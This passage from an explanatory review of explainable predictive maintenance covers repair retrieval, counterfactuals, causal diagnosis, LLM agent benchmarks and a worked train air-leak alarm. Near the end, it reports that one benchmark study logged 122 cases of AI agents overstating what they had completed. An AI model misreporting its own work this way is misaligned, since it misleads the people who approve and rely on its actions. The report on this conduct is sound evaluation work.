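The main outcomes would be whether the first repair removed the fault, what the parts, labour and downtime cost, and how long the machine took to run properly again. The researchers should also count the healthy parts that technicians replaced after false alarms, which would directly measure over-reliance.

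Such an experiment would need many more people than the one in Toronto. Suppose technicians who see only the warning replace a healthy part after 50% of false alarms, and an explanation reduces this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 50 technicians per display, or 150 in total, if each technician's two responses are only weakly correlated. Including more false alarms would reduce the number of technicians needed, but they might then learn to distrust every warning. Researchers would probably have to recruit from several companies to find enough technicians.

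Hughes and colleagues developed their cost criteria, which specify how much explanations would need to save, partly for use in future investigations. This experiment could measure the actual savings.

A later version could also have technicians write down a diagnosis before they open the explanation. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they make their own decision before seeing it.

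A training centre cannot reproduce missing spare parts or a full workshop schedule. In a second trial, researchers could add explanations to a random selection of real alarms in working depots, without planting faults or false alarms. They would need to follow each machine for several months and link its repeat visits, so that they do not count a wrong repair as a success.

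## Prototypes that offer a diagnosis or an action

A technician who gets a ranking of sensors still has to work out which part is faulty and what to do about it. Several research groups have built software that does some of this work, such as finding past repairs, suggesting changes in how the machine runs, tracing symptoms to components or putting the checks in order. Researchers have also tried language models for these tasks. Most of the tests compare the software's answers with known labels, so they provide better evidence about diagnosis than about repairs.

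### Past cases and their repairs

Hamilton and Ali describe case-based reasoning as a way to solve a new problem by finding similar past cases and adapting their solutions. Unlike a sensor chart, it can give a technician a repair that someone has already carried out.

Trilla and Mijatovic (2024), in *Industrial-Grade Smart Troubleshooting through Causal Technical Language Processing*, built a troubleshooting system at the train maker Alstom. Each repair record lists the subsystem, the cause, the repair and a description of the problem. The software groups the descriptions and repairs by meaning, then estimates the most likely cause and category of repair. It passes the matching records to a language model, which writes the advice. On projects with 4,000 to 20,000 records each, the software identified the correct cause more than 80% of the time on average.

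A correct diagnosis can still give a technician very little information. In the paper's worked example, the software assigned a 90% probability to the correct cause of a tram's brake fault, "Part physically damaged", but that label does not identify the part. The software split the remaining 10% equally among the other 19 causes, so no cause stood out as the second most likely. The most likely of the 302 repair categories had a probability of only 5.7%.

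The workshop had found corroded pins at a disconnected switch and fitted new wiring. The fault remained, so the workshop also changed a proximity switch. The language model suggested eight repairs, including new bolts, axle seals and a damaged mudflap, but none involved a switch. Its general advice to look for corrosion came closest to what the workshop found. Trilla and Mijatovic call the results reasonably promising because most of the suggestions correctly advised replacing something. They also instructed the model never to give "too specific details", which probably worsened the results.

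Finding the right record is harder when technicians use different words for the same problem, such as "verdigris" and "corrosion". *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) compares search methods on *FailureSensorIQ* (2025), a multiple-choice test about which sensors reveal which failures. Searching by meaning, alone or combined with keywords, worked better than searching by keywords alone, but the test doesn't cover repairs.

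Retrieval can also repeat old mistakes. If the records contain a wrong repair, the software would recommend it to the next technician who gets the same alarm. One safeguard would be to show whether the problem returned after each recorded repair.

### Changes that the machine can make

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would give a better forecast, so it seems closer to an instruction, but the change may be impossible. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a car that uses too much fuel. If a model has learned that cars use little fuel with the engine off, its counterfactual might be to keep the current speed and turn off the engine.

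Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026), in *SurvCF(t)*, try to prevent such advice in forecasts of remaining life. Their method has three steps:

1. Engineers mark which readings someone could change, such as those that depend on how a truck is driven. The program must leave the others alone.
2. The program alters the marked readings in the last 20 records until the predicted life rises by a chosen percentage. It keeps each reading within its usual range and penalises changes that are large, jerky or unusual.
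3. It restores the readings one at a time, wherever the forecast still meets the target without the change.

On Scania's Component X data, the method achieved a 5% longer predicted life in 37.9% of cases (consistent with 25 of 66 trucks) and a 50% longer one in 15.2%. The truck featured in the paper needed changes to only three of eight activity counters to raise its predicted life from 77 to 97 time steps. But the average solution for the 5% target changed almost seven of the eight, which would be difficult for a driver to do.

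These figures count a suggestion as successful if the same model then predicts a longer life. No one tested the suggestions by driving a truck differently and checking whether the component lasted longer. The model learned from past records, so it could make the same mistake as the invented model that advised a higher load for worn pumps. The altered readings also describe past driving, so a fleet manager would have to turn them into a rule for the coming weeks without knowing whether the effect would carry over.

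The method might not even exclude the moving car with its engine off. Suppose speed is a fixed reading and engine speed an editable one. An engine speed of zero is within the usual range because vehicles are often parked. The program penalises unusual combinations but does not forbid them, and its final plausibility check covers only the editable readings, which would leave out the car's speed.

*FACE* (De Bie and Flach, 2019) looks for a path from the current state to the desired one through states that are common in the data. This would probably exclude the moving car with its engine off, since the records would contain few such cases. But it might not exclude reversing wear, which is impossible for a bearing. The records of an ageing bearing form a continuous path from healthy to worn, and a program could follow that path backwards, so engineers would have to rule out the backward steps.

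Where such rules are hard to write, people can label each suggestion as feasible or not, and the generator can be trained on their labels. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) tested this method on simulated data and a dataset about incomes, so the method's value in a workshop is unknown.

Operators cannot fix many faults by adjusting the machine. *Explainable Anomaly Detection* (2024) generated counterfactuals for worn bearings in the form of realistic healthy readings. This was a proof of concept for maintainers who are away from their tools and want to know what might keep a vehicle going. A driver can reduce speed or load but cannot directly change a bearing's vibration. Counterfactuals are therefore most useful for deciding how to run a machine until it is repaired.

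### Tracing symptoms back to causes

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the earlier example of a clogged radiator, the arrows would run from the radiator to the coolant temperature, then to the controller and the pump speed. Software that finds an unusual pump speed can follow the arrows backwards and list the radiator as a possible cause, even though the coolant temperature looks normal.

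A fault tree starts from one failure, such as low brake pressure, and splits it into possible causes. An "or" branch means any one of the causes is enough, for example a leak or a stopped compressor. An "and" branch means several must occur together, such as the failure of both a main pump and its backup. A technician can cross off branches as checks rule them out. Both kinds of diagram help to locate a fault, but only if they include the real cause.

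Adding causal mathematics does not by itself make a diagnosis sound. Trilla and Mijatovic estimate the best repair S for a reported problem O with

P(S | do(O)) = Σ P(C | Z) × P(S | C, Z, O) × P(Z)

where C is the cause, Z is the subsystem, and the sum runs over all causes and subsystems. The aim is to remove misleading correlations that arise because subsystems differ in both their problems and their repairs. But the formula weights each cause by how common it is in the subsystem, P(C | Z), and not by how well it fits the report.

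Suppose switches cause 10% of all brake faults but 80% of those in which an axle fails to brake. For a report that an axle fails to brake, the formula would still give switches a weight of 10%, because "do(O)" describes what would happen if someone imposed the report from outside, whereas a technician wants to use the report to infer the cause. Trilla and Mijatovic mention that the calculation can use only the most likely cause from a separate diagnosis, which would largely avoid this problem.

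Software can also name the right component but explain the fault incompletely. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 attempts by language-model agents to diagnose failures in networks of software services. Agents that found the faulty service often failed to reconstruct how the fault had spread, especially the links between the affected services. A prototype that guarded against common errors, such as skipped steps and misread data, raised the share of faults located by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across 14 setups. Knowing how a fault spread also matters in machines, where faults travel through pipes and shafts instead of network calls. A workshop that replaces a seized bearing without noticing the blocked oil line may soon have to replace the bearing again.

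### Physics and explicit rules

A physical model calculates what the readings should be, and a persistent difference between the calculated and actual readings can point to a specific problem. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a steel rolling mill, where the Bland–Ford model of 1948 predicts the force and torque on the rolls within milliseconds. If the actual force is higher than predicted, an engineer can consider a short list of causes, such as poor lubrication. The size of the difference also gives some indication of how severe the problem is.

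In the same mill, friction, lubrication and heat transfer are so hard to describe that both simple and detailed physical models can miss the real behaviour. Training a neural network on the difference between the physical model's output and the measurements makes forecasts more accurate, but part of each forecast then comes from a black box again. Technicians may also find differential equations no easier to read than a neural network.

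Niggemann's method for finding a faulty pump worked well in simulation because each pump had its own measurable effect on the tank levels. Many parts of complex machines have no measurable effect of their own.

Explicit rules, such as those for the Porto metro, are easier to read but can be wrong or incomplete. According to Hamilton and Ali, traditional rule-based systems tend to be less accurate than neural networks, raise many false alarms and need constant tuning by experts. They propose combining the two and also using the rules as tests. For example, a rule might state that a compressor's motor draws no current when it is off. If a diagnosis breaks this rule, either the diagnosis contains an error or a sensor is faulty.

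### Which check comes first

Suppose low air pressure has three possible causes, exactly one of which is present, and each check gives a certain answer.

| Suspect | Probability | Time to check | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 20% | 5 minutes | 4% |
| Hose | 30% | 10 minutes | 3% |
| Valve | 50% | 60 minutes | 0.8% |

A technician who checks the most likely cause first needs 66 minutes on average. Checking components in order of probability per minute, highest first, leaves the valve until last and takes 43 minutes on average, the shortest possible under these assumptions. This method requires the probability that each component is at fault and the time needed to check it, and a ranking of sensors provides neither. It can also fail if a check disturbs the machine or if two faults are present.

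*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested step-by-step diagnosis on a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. An LLM agent first received all eight sensor readings. At each turn it named a fault, chose an action such as descaling, and picked one sensor to read afterwards. The run ended when the agent was right or after ten turns.

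Of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was most often right on the first attempt, in 61.1% of runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet needed the fewest attempts, averaging 1.74, compared with 5 for random guessing without repeats. Three smaller models at first did little better than the 11% expected from guessing. They improved considerably when the prompt listed the faults they had already ruled out, so part of their problem was keeping track of those faults.

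The simulation was easier than real maintenance in one respect, because the agent learned immediately whether each diagnosis was right. A workshop may learn this only after it has replaced the part. The test also counted every turn equally, so it measured how many attempts an agent needed, not whether it chose the cheapest ones.

### Agents that read manuals and work orders

A language model can read a repair note that fits no standard form, and an agent built on one can query databases, run programs and write work orders. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 141 tasks about data-centre cooling equipment, with sensor readings, lists of failure types and 11 years of work orders. One task was to forecast a chiller's energy use. The right response was to notice that the chiller had been off all week, which made a sensible forecast impossible.

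*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 39 tools, including programs that estimate remaining life, check vibration limits and compare maintenance costs. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026), agents built the predictive models themselves. Each agent got data from some machines and had two hours to write a program, which then had to work on machines or operating conditions that were not in the data. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) used the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant to test whether language models make good use of a diagnosis from a conventional program.

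| Test | Best or average result | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues: questions about cooling equipment | 66% of tasks completed | Models from 2025 or earlier |
| Li and colleagues: choosing and running tools | 80.8% of 99 tasks | Claude Code |
| McCabe and colleagues: simulated espresso machine | 61.1% right at the first attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Kim: chemical plant, with a conventional diagnosis supplied | 77.4% right | Average of seven 2026 models |
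| Chen and colleagues: building predictive models | 43% of a simple baseline's error removed | GPT-6 Astra |

The scores can't be compared because they measure different things. The cooling-equipment score is also old, and current models would probably do better. The benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining sources or following connections between machines that no document states outright. It addresses these failures with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which pump feeds which boiler.

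Results also varied widely between machines. In additional tests, Patel and colleagues' agents completed only 26.7% of 15 tasks on the Porto metro's compressor data, but nearly all of 42 tasks from a system in live use. *FailureSensorIQ* found that the strongest models of 2025 came close to experts on its questions. Their scores dropped when researchers reworded the questions or added distractions, which matters because technicians' notes are seldom as tidy as exam questions.

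Agents now do well at building the models that raise the alarms. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra's programs with 30 implementations of published methods on four datasets, and only six of the 30 did better. A run took 32 minutes of active time on average. About one run in twelve still produced a program worse than the simple baseline, so an engineer would need to test each program before relying on it. Agents could greatly increase the number of accurate alarms workshops receive without changing the work of acting on each one.

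Li and colleagues found that agents were better at calling tools than at planning when to call them. Success fell by 21.3 percentage points when agents had to find the relevant data themselves. Past records can suggest a repair, but setting a deadline usually requires a calculation. An agent that could run battery-life forecasts solved all five forecasting tasks in each of three attempts. When it could only retrieve equivalent evidence as text, it solved just one of the tasks in all three attempts.

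Kim's result is a reason not to simply put a language model on top of an existing diagnostic program. The models were right in 64.7% of cases alone and 77.4% when given the program's diagnosis, but the program alone was right in 83.3%. In the 295 cases where a model alone was wrong and the program was right, the model was still wrong 140 times after seeing the program's diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis from the program changed a model's correct answer to a wrong one much less often, in 15 of 99 cases. The prompt described the program's diagnosis as a prior and not as physical evidence, which may have led the models to give it too little weight, but explicitly instructing them to weigh the two sources did not remove the gap.

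A company that adds a chat assistant to its monitoring system should therefore compare the assistant with the old system as well as with an assistant that works without that system. Choosing the better answer in every case would have given 92.8%, so combining the two well could improve results a lot.

None of these tests followed a crew that repaired machines on an agent's advice. The 42 tasks from live use come closest, but they measure correct answers rather than successful repairs.

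### How a fluent explanation goes wrong

A language model writes text that fits its instructions and the material it has read, so a sentence can sound right without matching any fact about the machine. In the tram example, one of the retrieved records contained a technician's shorthand note that the previous shift had handed over the job of tightening some bolts. The note was about who would do the work, but the model listed "failure of handover from the off-coming shift" as a possible cause of the brake fault.

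Trilla and Mijatovic remark that the model's text is clearer and better spelled than the staff's own records. This makes the mistake harder to spot. If each claim linked to its record, a technician could see within seconds that the note was about bolts. But a link cannot show that a record is relevant, and the bolt repair, though it did happen, had nothing to do with the switch.

Checking a diagnosis against physics can expose errors that a link would not reveal. If an assistant is right to blame a leak, for example, the pressure should also fall while the compressor is off. In one of Kim's tests on bearings, adding physical evidence specific to each type of fault also made the language models less likely to give up a correct diagnosis after wrong advice. Giving them more time to reason did not clearly solve the problem in the chemical plant.

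McCabe and colleagues had a second model rate how sound each agent's reasons were, and the ratings were at least 24% higher when the diagnosis was right. Letting agents revise their reasons before answering improved the first diagnosis for two of the three smaller models. When an agent's first diagnosis varied a lot from run to run, finding the fault took 4.85 turns on average instead of 2.46, so a workshop could send such cases straight to an experienced technician.

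### Can software plan the whole repair?

In 2023, Pashami and colleagues called it unrealistic to expect software to produce a complete repair plan, because people could not formalise enough of the context for a computer to reason about it. However, they accepted that prescriptive maintenance could in principle run automatically.

Language models have weakened the part of this argument about formalisation, because an agent can read a shift note, a supplier's email or a weather forecast without anyone first turning it into variables. Agents can also choose diagnostic tools, compare costs and draft work orders. They seem capable of handling a routine job with good records, such as replacing a filter that is in stock.

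Planning was nevertheless a weak point in the older tests. Two of the smaller models that Patel and colleagues tested each completed 18 of 22 tasks on failures and sensors, but one completed only 2 of 36 tasks on work orders and the other only 7. Larger and newer models should do better, but the shortage of suitable public data makes it hard to measure by how much. Patel and colleagues reviewed 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with any work orders or operational context, and none that linked a machine's sensor history to the action people then took.

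Unwritten facts remain a problem for any planner. The field studies contain several examples: pilots round up their flight hours, a spare part exists only in the stock list, and control-room technicians know which locations tend to give false alarms. A more capable model could not find these facts in a database, but it could ask about them. When Patel and colleagues let specialist agents question the agent in charge, task completion rose from 59% to 66% for one model. In a workshop, the agent would have to detect that information might be missing and then question people, who may be busy.

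The general claim that software cannot plan a full repair is therefore too strong, although no test has yet shown an agent doing so reliably in a real depot. It is more useful for an owner to ask which facts a plan depends on and how many of them are in the records. The answers will differ between a data centre with 11 years of work orders and a small workshop that keeps its stock list on a whiteboard.

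If an agent proposes the plan, the person who approves it needs a different explanation from the technician looking for the fault, who needs the evidence for each suspected fault. The approver needs to know what the plan assumes about parts, people and time, when someone last confirmed each assumption, and what the next-best plan would cost. The approver should also see which steps are hard to undo, such as hiring a crane vessel.

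Agents' reports on their own work need checking too. Patel and colleagues logged 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. An order number from the stock system is better evidence that a part is on its way than an agent's claim to have ordered it.

### One alarm, worked through

In this invented example, an autoencoder raises an alarm at 9:00 for the air system of train 14. The largest reconstruction errors are in the compressor's motor current and the tank pressure. The compressor normally runs 40% of the time and now runs 70%.

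Either a worn compressor or an air leak could explain this, but the pressure readings can distinguish them. When healthy, the compressor delivers 1,000 litres of air a minute, measured at normal atmospheric pressure, so running 70% of the time instead of 40% means the train uses an extra 300 litres a minute. With the compressor off, pressure in the 500-litre tank falls 0.6 bar a minute faster than normal, which is an extra loss of 500 × 0.6 = 300 litres a minute. The two figures agree, so air is escaping. A worn compressor would also run longer, but it would not make the pressure fall faster while it is off.

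The depot has records of 50 earlier leaks with a confirmed cause. The suspension hose was at fault in 30, the tank's drain valve in 15 and the tank's pipework in 5. The software estimates the deadline from the compressor's running time, which has risen by 5 percentage points an hour since 3:00 and at that rate would reach 100% at 15:00. Earlier leaks grew by between 4 and 7.5 points an hour, which gives a range from 13:00 to 16:30.

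The operator and the workshop planner then get this message:

| Part of the message | Text |
|---|---|
| Location | Train 14 is losing air, most likely through the suspension hose. |
| Evidence | The compressor runs 70% of the time (normal: 40%). With it off, tank pressure falls 0.6 bar a minute faster than normal. Both figures give a loss of about 300 litres a minute. |
| Confidence | Hose 60%, drain valve 30%, tank pipework 10%, from 50 confirmed leaks. Open the records here. |
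| Deadline | Take the train out of service by 12:00. The compressor may stop keeping up between 13:00 and 16:30. |
| Check | When the train stands empty at 10:20, shut off the air to the suspension for two minutes. If the pressure loss returns to normal, the hose side is leaking. If not, suspect the drain valve (75%) or the pipework (25%). |
| Options | A: check at 10:20, then workshop at 12:00; one service cancelled. B: workshop now, without the check; three services cancelled. |
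| Not known | Is a technician free at 10:20? Has anyone reserved the last hose in stock? |

The two-minute check is worth doing because it would reduce the workshop's errors from 40% of cases to 10%. Without the check, the workshop would always prepare a new hose. It could instead use the result to choose between replacing the hose and replacing the drain valve, and would then be wrong only when the pipework is leaking.

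Most of the message comes from sources other than the autoencoder. Repair records supply the location and confidence, a short calculation supplies the evidence, and the timetable supplies the options. An engineer would have to write the calculation and approve the check in advance for this type of train. The operator has a reason to reply, because only people at the depot can answer the last two questions.

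The percentages are only as reliable as the 50 records they are based on. After the repair, the workshop should record the result of the check, the part it replaced, and whether the pressure returned to normal. If it records only the part, an unnecessary hose replacement will raise the percentage for the hose in the next message.
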